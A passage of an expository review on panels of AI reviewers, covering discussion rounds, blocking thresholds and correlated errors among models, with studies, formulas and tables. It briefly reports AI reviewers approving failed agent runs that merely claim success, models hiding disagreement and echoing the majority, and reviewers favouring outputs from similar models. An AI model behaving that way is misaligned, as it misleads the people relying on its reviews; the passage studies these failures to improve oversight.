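Each figure after discussion has a standard error of between 2 and 6 points, so the consistency of the gains is more convincing than any single gain. The smaller models did less well. Across all 22 combinations of model and benchmark, discussion beat the majority vote in 15, tied in one and lost in six. The largest loss was on BIG-Bench, where Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 74.0%.

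Long discussions are expensive, so Hu and colleagues designed a rule for stopping early. After each round, a program counts how many of the *k* reviewers are right on each item. It then fits a mixture of two Beta-Binomial distributions to these counts:

$$S_t \sim w_t\, \mathrm{BB}(k, \alpha_1^t, \beta_1^t) + (1 - w_t)\, \mathrm{BB}(k, \alpha_2^t, \beta_2^t)$$

An ordinary binomial distribution would give every item the same chance of a right verdict. A Beta-Binomial distribution lets that chance vary, and using two allows for one group of items that most reviewers get right and another that most get wrong. The weight *w* is the share of items in the first group. From the fit, the program draws a cumulative curve *F*, which gives the share of cases where the reviewers' accuracy is below any level ψ. It then compares this round's curve with the last one using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic,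 which is the largest vertical gap between the two:

$$D_t = \max_{0 \le \psi \le 1} \left| F_t(\psi) - F_{t-1}(\psi) \right|$$

The discussion stops when the gap stays below 0.05 for two rounds in a row. This happened after two to eight rounds, and accuracy was at most about one point lower than with all ten rounds.

The rule counts correct verdicts, so it needs the ground truth, which a working panel doesn't have. A developer could still use it on labelled examples to choose a number of rounds in advance. But with Gemini, simply stopping after three rounds came within 0.7 points of the adaptive rule on every benchmark, while the adaptive rule used four to eight rounds.

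By the second round on JudgeBench, the seven reviewers were usually either all correct or all incorrect. Discussion therefore tends to eliminate narrow votes and the warning they provide, which is another reason to keep the first verdicts.

### Jurors who disclose evidence in rounds

Hu and colleagues' model does not specify what the reviewers know or when they choose to reveal it. Bauer and Haret (2026), in *You All Need to Hear This*, address both questions with a model of a group choosing between two options. The better option is defined as the one with more evidence in its favour. Each juror starts with a random sample of the evidence and votes for the option with more support in that sample.

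Jurors then learn how the group voted. Those who disagree with the result disclose all the evidence for their side that isn't yet public, while those who agree stay silent. Everyone adds the new evidence to their own and votes again. The discussion ends when nobody disagrees with the result or the dissenters have nothing new to disclose.

Bauer and Haret prove what happens as the number of jurors grows without limit. Suppose there are 100 items of evidence, 60 for the better option and 40 for the worse one. Each juror starts with an odd number of items, to avoid ties:

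| Items per juror | What happens | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 39 | The first majority is right, but dissenters disclose all 40 opposing items and everyone switches | Wrong |
| 41 to 63 | The majority switches in the same way, but a few holdouts then disclose all 60 supporting items and win it back | Right |
| 69 to 79 | Dissenters disclose all 40 items, but most jurors already hold more than 40 on the other side | Right |
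| 81 or more | Every juror votes for the better option at the start | Right |

(The theorem doesn't settle 65 and 67.) In the first row, discussion turns a correct verdict into a wrong one because, under the rule about who speaks, the majority never presents its evidence and the jurors hear only one side. If the jurors disclosed all their evidence, they would all hold the same 100 items and choose correctly. A panel should therefore ask approving reviewers for their reasons too, as the five-step protocol does.

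The result in the second row is of little help to a small panel, because a juror with 41 items holds out only if all 41 favour the better option, and the chance of that is about one in 10 trillion. Bauer and Haret also found in simulations that discussion worked well when evidence for the better option was slightly harder to find, because its supporters then began in the minority and so were the ones who spoke.

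The model gives every item of evidence the same weight and doesn't allow jurors to reject false items. Real reviewers can do better, since one log entry may outweigh any number of passed tests, but a false claim can also persuade them.

### Giving reviewers different information

If discussion works by passing evidence around, a developer might make it more useful by giving each reviewer different evidence at the start. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 375 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with up to 30 documents for each. Three copies of GPT-5.4 mini all received the more relevant half of the documents, and each also received its own portion of the rest. Each copy made a forecast, read the others' forecasts and reasons, and then forecast again.

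The theory behind the method concerns correlated errors. Let ρ be the public share of the evidence, and let *V* be the variance of the errors that come from public or private evidence. The correlation *r* between two reviewers' errors is then

$$r = \left[\,1 + \left(\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\right)^{2} \frac{V_{\text{private}}}{V_{\text{public}}}\,\right]^{-1}$$

If all the evidence is public, the correlation is 1. If half is public and the two variances are equal, it is 0.5. This assumes that errors from different documents are independent, which is doubtful when all the documents concern the same event.

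The researchers then changed one feature of the method at a time. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better.

| Set-up | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 77.9% | 0.178 |
| No discussion | 74.1% | 0.206 |
| Forecasts exchanged without reasons | 70.4% | 0.211 |
| Same documents for everyone | 75.7% | 0.193 |
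| Third round added | 75.7% | 0.196 |

Sharing reasons made the largest difference. Exchanging forecasts without reasons was worse than not talking, which supports the point of the example with A, B and C.

The evidence for splitting up the documents is weaker. The full method beat the version with shared documents by 2.2 points, or about eight questions. Over three runs, the full method averaged only 76.7%, with a Brier score of 0.189, so much of the difference may be chance. Splitting is also risky in reviewing, because a reviewer can't notice a flaw in a file it never receives. It may be safer to give every reviewer the whole output and assign each a different check, such as running the tests or reading the logs.

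### Holding different evidence and sharing it

In all these results, discussion can help when a reviewer has evidence that the others lack. That evidence can come from separate documents, but reviewers can also notice different things in the same text. This may be why two copies of GPT-4 in Li, Patel and Du's experiments agreed with the experts more often after discussion (77.9% of the time) than they did alone (72.9% and 75.7%).

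Different evidence helps a group only if its members mention it. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which a group can find the right answer only by combining facts that its members hold separately. *Consilience* (2026) recounts that human groups tend to discuss the facts everyone already knows. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) tested 15 models on such tasks and found a similar weakness. The models could solve the tasks alone when they had all the facts, but groups of them did not reliably bring out the facts only one member held.

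Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, estimate how much silence a group can afford. In their model, a member that disagrees with the majority hides its disagreement with probability *c*. A group can recover from an almost entirely wrong start only if *c* is below

$$c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}$$

where *a* is the probability that a member who hides its view then adopts the majority's, and γ is the net rate at which open disagreement moves members towards the right answer. If *a* is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the limit is about 0.55, so dissenters must speak up at least 45% of the time. In tests with nine models, the gain from discussion shrank as *c* rose above the limit. It almost vanished when the researchers forced dissenters always to repeat the majority's answer. Telling the models to answer honestly made them hide their disagreement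 less often, and a developer can add that instruction to a review panel at almost no cost.

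## The case for letting a few reviewers block approval

Discussion helps a lone dissenter only if it raises its objection and the other reviewers accept it. A panel can also protect dissent through its voting rule, by letting one or two rejections block an output. The blocking threshold is the number of rejections needed to block an output. With five reviewers, it is three under majority rule, two if approval takes four votes, and one if approval must be unanimous. Every reviewer's rejection counts equally, unlike in a panel where one named reviewer holds a veto.

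Supporters of letting a few reviewers block approval point out that AI reviewers tend to be lenient. A lenient reviewer approves many bad outputs but rarely rejects sound ones, so its rejection is stronger evidence than its approval. Majority rule gives the two equal weight. Supporters add that a false approval often does more harm than a false rejection.

There is a fair amount of evidence that AI reviewers are lenient. In *OSReward* (2026), which tests how well models judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer, false approvals outnumbered false rejections by three to one, and by about two to one among the strongest reviewers. The reviewers relied more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots, so they tended to approve failed runs that ended with a claim of success. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60–65% of the errors made by the three best small reviewers were false approvals.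 These figures depend partly on how many bad outputs each test contains, so error rates are more informative.

Majorities also outvote reviewers that are right. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined 27 cases in which three reviewers checked a claim against conflicting evidence and the panel wrongly took a side. In 13 of them, two reviewers had outvoted a third that flagged the conflict. When one flag was enough to decide the verdict, the panel took a side on 10.0% of claims with conflicting evidence instead of 18.7%. In the other 14 cases, all three reviewers made the same mistake, so changing the number of flags required could not have corrected the verdict.

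### How costs set the threshold

In the five-reviewer example, each reviewer approves 90% of sound outputs and 30% of bad ones. The possible thresholds from majority upwards then give these results:

| Approvals required | Rejections that block | Sound outputs approved | Bad outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 99.1% | 16.3% |
| 4 | 2 | 91.9% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 1 | 59.0% | 0.24% |

The best choice depends on how common bad outputs are and what each error costs. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, combine these into one number:

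$$\kappa = \frac{\text{share of bad outputs} \times \text{cost of a false approval}}{\text{share of sound outputs} \times \text{cost of a false rejection}}$$

If the panel requires *k* approvals, its expected loss, up to a constant factor, is

$$R_k = P(\text{fewer than } k \text{ approve} \mid \text{sound}) + \kappa\, P(\text{at least } k \text{ approve} \mid \text{bad})$$

Raising the requirement from *k* to *k* + 1 changes the verdict only on outputs with exactly *k* approvals. It therefore reduces the loss if

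$$\frac{P(\text{exactly } k \text{ approve} \mid \text{sound})}{P(\text{exactly } k \text{ approve} \mid \text{bad})} < \kappa$$

In the example, this ratio is 0.55 for three approvals and 11.6 for four. Requiring four approvals is therefore best when κ is between 0.55 and 11.6, and requiring unanimity is best when κ is higher. If sound and bad outputs are equally common and a false approval is as bad as a false rejection, κ is 1, and the panel should still require four approvals solely because the reviewers are lenient.

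Bad outputs are often rarer than that. Suppose they make up 100 of every 1,000. Requiring four approvals instead of three stops 13 more bad outputs but rejects 66 more sound ones, which is worthwhile if a false approval does more than about five times as much harm as a false rejection. Requiring five instead of four stops only about three more bad outputs and rejects 295 more sound ones, which is worthwhile only if a false approval does more than about 104 times as much harm.

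Li and Hai tested the method on votes from 28 models on four tasks, including code review and fact-checking. They estimated the reviewers' error rates on half of the items, chose thresholds for values of κ from 0.25 to 4, and measured the losses on the other half. Loss-based thresholds cut the average loss by 12.9% compared with majority rule, even when the reviewers were treated as independent. Allowing for shared errors increased the reduction to 15.7%. Some of the reduction came from laxer thresholds, because κ was below 1 in some cases, so the result supports loss-based thresholds more than strictness in general.

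### Fourteen reviewers of programming feedback

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for a low blocking threshold. They had 14 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. All 14 then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. People labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid.

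Most reviewers recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but typically less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised the largest share of invalid feedback, at 53.5%, but also the smallest share of valid feedback, at 83.8%. Overall accuracy can be high despite this weakness, because a reviewer that approved everything would be right about 92.5% of the time.

Jain and colleagues wanted to estimate what share of each author model's feedback was valid. They compared the panel's estimate with the human one and reported the largest gap among the six models:

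| Method | Largest error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Worst single reviewer | 17.6 |
| Majority (8 of 14 approvals) | 14.8 |
| Majority after repairing missing answers | 4.8 |
| Blocking threshold of 4 after the same repairs | 2.8 |

Missing answers explain most of the majority rule's poor result. Of all judgments, 9.7% counted as missing because the program could not use them, for example when a reviewer misquoted the feedback or invented a label such as "partially valid". The majority rule needed eight approvals, so each missing answer counted against the feedback. Matching near-identical text and correcting labels reduced the missing share to 3.5%.

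The blocking threshold counts explicit rejections, so missing answers barely affected it. Requiring 11 approvals out of 14 would be the same rule only if every reviewer answered. However, a reviewer that fails to answer can't block anything. That does little harm when most outputs are sound, but a panel that guards against something dangerous should ask the reviewer again.

Jain and colleagues call their rule a minority veto, although no reviewer can block an output alone. It caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for majority voting, and accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. At those rates, if 75 of every 1,000 pieces of feedback are invalid, the panel blocks 23 invalid pieces and 42 valid ones, and lets 52 invalid ones through. The two kinds of error nearly cancel out in the panel's estimate of the share of valid feedback, which is 93.5% instead of the true 92.5%. The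 rule is therefore much better at scoring a model than at deciding which feedback a student should see.

A lower threshold would not have solved this. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback was approved by all 14 reviewers, so it would have passed even if approval had to be unanimous. Requiring unanimity would also have rejected much of the valid feedback, because only about 58% of it was approved by all 14.

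Other developers also can't copy the four-out-of-14 rule, because Jain and colleagues chose it for giving the smallest error on feedback that people had already labelled. When they tested the rule on author models held out from the tuning, without repairing the missing answers, the largest error was 4.4 points.

### Correcting the estimate instead of the votes

A developer who has human labels can also use them to correct for leniency directly. Jain and colleagues did this with a regression. Let *g*ᵢ be the share of author model *i*'s feedback that is valid, *v*ⱼ⁺ the share of valid feedback that reviewer *j* recognises, and *v*ⱼ⁻ the share of invalid feedback that it catches. The reviewer should then approve this share of the model's feedback:

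$$\hat{P}_{ij} = g_i v_j^+ + (1 - g_i)(1 - v_j^-)$$

Suppose a reviewer approves 96% of valid feedback, 75% of invalid feedback, and 94% of the feedback a new model writes. If *g* is the share of the new model's feedback that is valid, then 0.94 = 0.96*g* + 0.75(1 − *g*), which gives *g* ≈ 90.5%. If the reviewer had approved 93%, the estimate would have been 85.7%. Because a lenient reviewer approves valid and invalid feedback at similar rates, a small change in its approval rate changes the estimate a lot.

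The regression reduces this problem by fitting all the models together, with 42 unknown quantities and 196 observed approval rates. It minimises

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + 2E_g + E_{v^+} + 10E_{v^-}$$

where *L*ₚᵣₑ𝒹 measures the mismatch between predicted and observed approval rates, and each *E* is the typical gap between the estimates and the values from human labels. Jain and colleagues found the weights by trial. The largest weight is on the reviewers' ability to catch invalid feedback, which is where their bias lies.

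Without any labelled author models, the regression's largest error was 15.8 points. One labelled model made the regression as accurate as the best blocking threshold, and five brought the error down to 1.2 points. Calibrating on five models leaves only one of the six for testing, so the 1.2 is an average over six single-model tests and is not strictly comparable with the largest errors for voting. But even the worst choice of calibration models beat the best voting rule.

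The method assumes that a reviewer is equally lenient towards every author model, which would be false if reviewers favored their own outputs. It also doesn't identify which outputs are bad, so a panel that has to approve or reject each output still needs a threshold. Labeling takes a lot of work too. Annotating five of the six models took about 200 person-hours.

### Unanimous juries for database queries

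Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested the strictest rule on a task where they could check the answers by running them. They had 15 open-weight models write database queries for 82 plain-language requests about an online shop. A query counted as correct only if it returned the same results as a human-written query on ten different databases. The six models that got the most queries right became the reviewers. They judged all 492 queries the six had written, including their own, without seeing the results.

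Ullah and Serwadda tried all 63 possible panels of one to six reviewers, requiring unanimity for approval. Some single reviewers approved nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best pairs and trios brought false approvals below about 60% while still approving nearly all correct queries. Panels of four and five approved few wrong queries but also fewer correct ones.

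Under unanimity, an extra reviewer can by definition only take approvals away, so false approvals can't rise as a panel grows. A better test is the true approval rate minus the false approval rate, which is 0 for a panel that can't tell good queries from bad. The difference was just under 0.4 for the best single reviewer and only slightly higher for the best pairs and trios. Ullah and Serwadda did not test majority rule, so their results don't show that unanimity is better.

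A panel's performance depended on which models were in it as well as how many. Panels that included both of OpenAI's gpt-oss models often ranked near the top for their size, while those with Gemma 3 27B or Code Llama 34B were more likely to rank near the bottom. Models that wrote queries well did not always review them well. CodeGemma 7B was among the five best writers but was the worst single reviewer.

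The same panel could also do well on one author model's queries and badly on another's. The larger gpt-oss model scored above 0.8 on Code Llama's queries, about twice its overall score. Ullah and Serwadda therefore recommend testing a panel on the author model it will review. But five of the six author models got almost every query right, so some of the scores for individual author models are probably based on a few wrong queries.

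### How much sound work gets blocked

Critics object that low thresholds for blocking reject too much good work. In the five-reviewer example, unanimity rejects 41% of sound outputs, and with ten such reviewers it would reject 65%. A single overly strict reviewer is enough to cause this problem. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven models review code, 80.4% of which was correct. Six rejected more code than was faulty. Doubao-Seed-1.6 rejected 52.6%, so under unanimity its votes alone would have kept the panel from approving even half of the code.

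Shu's panel also shows that reviewers aren't always lenient. When it split 4–3, it rejected 33.7% of the correct code, compared with 7.5% when the vote was less close. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models rejected a lot of correct code when the prompt also asked them to explain their verdict and propose a fix. A developer should therefore measure both error rates, using the panel's actual prompt, before lowering the threshold.

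Supporters point out that when reviewers are strong, many apparent false rejections are correct. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had a model check a mathematical proof repeatedly and rejected it if any check found a flaw. A majority vote among repeated checks hardly helped, because most checks missed the flaw. Their best version checked the whole proof first and then progressively smaller parts. With GPT-5 mini, it caught 84.2% of flawed proofs, up from about 68% with a single check, while the share of sound proofs accepted fell from 92.3% to 85.7%.

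Huang and colleagues then read a sample of proofs that human graders had marked as sound but the models had rejected. Of 20 that GPT-5 had rejected, nine contained critical errors that the graders had missed, nine contained minor slips, and only two had been rejected without basis. With the much weaker Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 rejections were baseless. Letting one objection block approval therefore works well only if the reviewers' objections are usually sound.

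A panel can also screen objections before counting them. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, accept a proof only if every run accepts it, but within each run a model first sets aside objections too minor for the user's purposes, such as typos. Extra runs found more errors but still raised more false alarms. When a person or a test can recheck blocked outputs, a false alarm leads only to an extra check, which raises κ and favours a lower threshold.

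### What the example assumes about independence

The 0.24% figure for unanimity comes from raising 0.3 to the fifth power. This is valid only if one reviewer's approval of a bad output doesn't make another's more likely. It also assumes that reviewers vote on their evidence and don't adjust their votes to suit the threshold. A misleading comment in the code could fool all five reviewers, and then requiring more approvals would add little protection.

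Li and Hai model this by giving each reviewer a score that is partly shared:

$$Z_i = \sqrt{\rho}\, W + \sqrt{1 - \rho}\, \varepsilon_i$$

Here *W* is the same for all reviewers, ε*ᵢ* is specific to reviewer *i*, and both are standard normal. A reviewer approves if its score falls below a cutoff, which is set to give the right approval rate. The correlation ρ averaged about 0.6 between open-weight models from different families. Putting 0.6 into the five-reviewer example gives:

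| Approvals required | Sound approved, independent | Sound approved, ρ = 0.6 | Bad approved, independent | Bad approved, ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.1% | 94% | 16.3% | 27% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 87% | 3.1% | 16% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 73% | 0.24% | 7.6% |

In this example, the reviewers share errors, so a unanimity rule approves about 30 times as many bad outputs as it would if their errors were independent. It also rejects fewer sound outputs, because reviewers that share errors tend to object to the same ones. Shared errors can therefore make unanimity the better choice, even though it lets through more bad outputs. If one output in ten is bad, requiring five approvals instead of four is better once a false approval is about 14 times as harmful as a false rejection. With independent errors, it would have to be 104 times as harmful.

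This calculation uses the same correlation for sound and bad outputs. If reviewers share more errors on bad outputs, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than approval by all but one reviewer, as in one of Li and Hai's examples with nine reviewers. Kohli found that nine reviewers were wrong on 9.1% of the items on which they all agreed.

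## Do different models make different mistakes?

Voting corrects a reviewer's mistake only if most of the panel doesn't share it. Sceptics think AI reviewers share so many mistakes that a panel is rarely worth its price. Different developers train their models on much of the same text and in similar ways, so when one reviewer misses a flaw, the others tend to miss it too. The panel then costs several times as much as one reviewer and reaches nearly the same verdicts. It can even do worse, because weaker members can outvote the strongest. On this view, a developer should find the best single reviewer and spend the rest of the money on something else.

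Some results suggest that different models often make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* tested all ten possible panels of three from its five best reviewers. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single reviewer 89.55%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best model answered 90.5% correctly. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. These models were answering questions, not reviewing, but a reviewer that believes a wrong answer will probably approve it.

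### The effective number of votes

Suppose two reviewers each approve 30% of bad outputs. If they err independently, both approve 9% of them. If they always make the same mistakes, both approve 30%. The correlation *r* between their errors places them on a scale between these cases. If each errs with probability *p*, then

$$r = \frac{P(\text{both wrong}) - p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

If both reviewers approve 17.2% of bad outputs, *r* is (0.172 − 0.09) ÷ 0.21, or 0.39.

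The effective number of votes converts this correlation into a number of independent reviewers. Let *e*ᵢ be 1 if reviewer *i* is wrong on an item and 0 if it is right, and let each *e*ᵢ have variance σ². The variance of the average over *k* reviewers includes *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances of *r*σ² each:

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i\right) = \frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)r\sigma^2}{k^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\big[1 + (k-1)r\big]$$

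For *m* independent reviewers, the variance would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine reviewers, so their effective number of votes is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. As *k* grows, the formula approaches 1/*r*, so at this correlation no panel can exceed about 2.6 effective votes:

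| Reviewers | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.391 | *r* = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

The number describes how much averaging steadies the result. It doesn't say how often the majority will be right, as Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, point out. Estimating that takes a further assumption about how the errors cluster. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, give each item its own chance *q* of fooling a reviewer and draw it from a Beta distribution:

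$$q \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(ps,\ (1-p)s\big), \qquad s = \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

The higher *r* is, the more items there are that almost all reviewers get wrong or almost all get right. For panels made up of repeated samples from one model, this method predicted the majority's accuracy to within 2 percentage points, while assuming that reviewers err independently typically gave an error of 8 or 9 points.

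In the running example of five reviewers, a correlation of 0.391 between the reviewers' errors gives a false approval rate of 27%, the same rate as in Li and Hai's model. Li and Hai use a correlation of 0.6, but it is between the reviewers' underlying scores. For reviewers that err 30% of the time, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39 between errors.

### Kohli's panel of nine

Kohli's nine models came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. For each item, Kohli used the label chosen by the majority of 100 people as the ground truth. Kohli also tested the panel on 1,000 items from RewardBench, where the reviewer picks the better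 of two answers.

Kohli then simulated a panel whose members were as accurate as the real ones but erred independently. He measured how often each model confused one label with another, separately for items with low, medium and high disagreement among the human annotators. The simulation therefore accounts for all the models doing worse on items that people also find ambiguous. For each item, it drew nine separate votes at the measured rates and took the majority, repeating this 10,000 times.

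| Dataset | Correlation | Effective votes | Panel | Best member | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the three datasets with 100 human labels per item, the real panel fell 22.0, 14.0 and 7.6 points short of the simulated one. It beat its best member only on MNLI, by two items in 1,000.

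All nine reviewers were wrong on 51 of the MNLI items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Some of these may not be real mistakes, since 36 of the 51 came from the third of items on which annotators disagreed most, and on average 35% of annotators had chosen the label that Kohli counted as the panel's error. But ambiguity can't explain most of the correlation, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

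People seem to err more independently than models do. Samples of ten labels from the human annotators amounted to 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 effective votes on the three datasets, about twice as many as the nine models. The comparison favours the people because their majority defines the right answer and they have ten labels to the models' nine, but neither advantage seems large enough to explain a twofold difference.

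Choosing models from different developers did little to reduce shared errors. The three pairs with the most correlated errors were Claude and Gemini (0.60), GPT-4o and Claude (0.59), and Mistral and DeepSeek (0.56). The correlation was only about 0.05 higher for pairs from the same developer than for other pairs. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93, since the best models tended to fail on the same hard items. Rewording the prompt or adding randomness left the number almost unchanged. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

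Kohli also tried to recover the lost accuracy by weighting the votes. Weighting reviewers by their measured accuracy gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other datasets. The Dawid-Skene method closed 10.5% of the gap to the simulated panel on AlphaNLI, the best result from a stable method. Another method, which used the correlations to choose the weights, raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

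Kohli concludes that no weighting can create a third independent vote. That is probably right for fixed weights, but at least one reviewer was right on 949 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and at least one of the 15 models in the Colombian study was right on 98.4% of questions. The difficulty is identifying which reviewer is right on a given item, which a vote count can't do.

### Why similar models approve each other's mistakes

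*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of shared errors, compared the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. It counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. This measure avoids mistaking accuracy for similarity, because two good models will agree on many right answers even if their errors have nothing in common.

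On the Helm leaderboard, where each question has three wrong options, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice would have given 33%. On the other leaderboard, from Hugging Face, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, which would raise agreement above the random rate. But tempting options are also one way that a whole panel of models can make the same mistake.

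Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more wrong answers, and so did more accurate models. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than the company. Sharing a developer raised the rate of shared wrong answers by about 2 points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. A panel made up of each company's best model may therefore be less varied than it appears.

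Shared errors also distort the scores a reviewer gives. Kim and colleagues used one model as the reviewer, treating its answers as the ground truth for the other models. Weaker models scored too high because the reviewer marked their answers correct when they made the same mistakes it did. Stronger models scored too low because the reviewer marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong.

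Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity more finely. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, so high agreement alone proves little. Their measure subtracts the agreement that accuracy would produce by chance:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

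Here *c*ₒᵦₛ is the probability that the two models choose the same option, and *c*ₑₓₚ is the same probability for independent models with the same accuracies. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means they always agree. Unlike simpler measures, the score counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

Goel and colleagues had nine models mark answers from 39 others without reference answers. Every reviewer gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Some of those higher marks are deserved, because strong models resemble strong reviewers. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and remained significant for all nine reviewers. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the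 smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% of its answers right compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen model.

A benchmark that excludes reviewers from the author model's developer removes one source of this favouritism, but it still allows reviewers from other companies that make the same mistakes as the author model. The problem may grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Harder questions explained little of this trend. The researchers did not establish its cause, and they tested only multiple-choice questions.

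### Newer models and other kinds of reviewer

Results from 2026 suggest that the trend has continued. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to only 1.41 independent votes. The errors of five small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.20 on the same pairs. Using models from different developers again made little difference. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between strong models from different companies, compared with 0.40 between three Gemini models.

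The two groups shared very few errors with each other, at an average correlation of 0.07. Combining six strong models with five small ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.88 to 3.83. That sounds like an argument for adding weak models to a panel, but the results were mixed:

| Panel | Effective votes, RewardBench | Majority right, RewardBench | Effective votes, PKU-SafeRLHF | Majority right, PKU-SafeRLHF |
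|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 1.41 | 93.3% | 1.37 | 68.0% |
| Six strong models | 1.88 | 90.0% | 1.96 | 67.3% |
| Six strong and five small | 3.83 | 91.5% | 3.11 | 71.3% |

The test used 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset on the safety and helpfulness of answers. The most varied panel did best on these pairs, while the least varied one did best on RewardBench. The differences were ten pairs and seven pairs. Variety is worth having only if it doesn't lower accuracy too much.

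Shared errors can also make a comparison between two systems look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues had ten reviewers vote on samples of 100 pairs of answers. On one kind of question, a test that counted all 1,000 votes as separate evidence gave a significant difference in 79% of samples, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once. On mathematics questions, the two tests almost always gave the same result.

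The easiest way to form a panel is to ask one model several times, but the votes are then the least independent. Yang and colleagues tested this with several models on a test called LLMBar. Repeated votes from Qwen3 models had error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, and those from MiniMax models 0.66 to 0.71. With the smallest Qwen3 model, one vote was right 46.3% of the time, three votes combined 47.5% and five 48.2%. Voting shouldn't be expected to help a reviewer that is wrong more often than right, so the correlations are better evidence than the accuracy figures of whether the votes were independent. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than independent reviewers would have.

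A reviewer with a different design might make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this with Jev, a model that returns only a probability for each permitted answer, with no explanation. The paper compared Jev with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 5,003 judgments from seven benchmarks. On the 84 graded-scale items where Jev was most confident in a wrong answer, the three language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

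The human labels may explain some of this. On the tasks with several raters per item, the raters had all agreed on only 10 of the 72 items in question. In one dataset, raters said that a reply made good use of a given fact when the conversation contained no fact at all. The models followed the written criterion and answered no, which counted as an error. A separate test on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, is small but more convincing, because the physicians had all agreed on 11 of the 12 items. The language models repeated Jev's error in 32 of 36 verdicts, where 10 were expected.

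Rao and Callison-Burch also combined the three language models by taking their median score. This panel was not significantly more accurate than the best single reviewer on any of the nine sets of items, and on one set it was 12.8 points worse. Adding Jev as a fourth member never produced a significant gain.

### How much a unanimous vote proves

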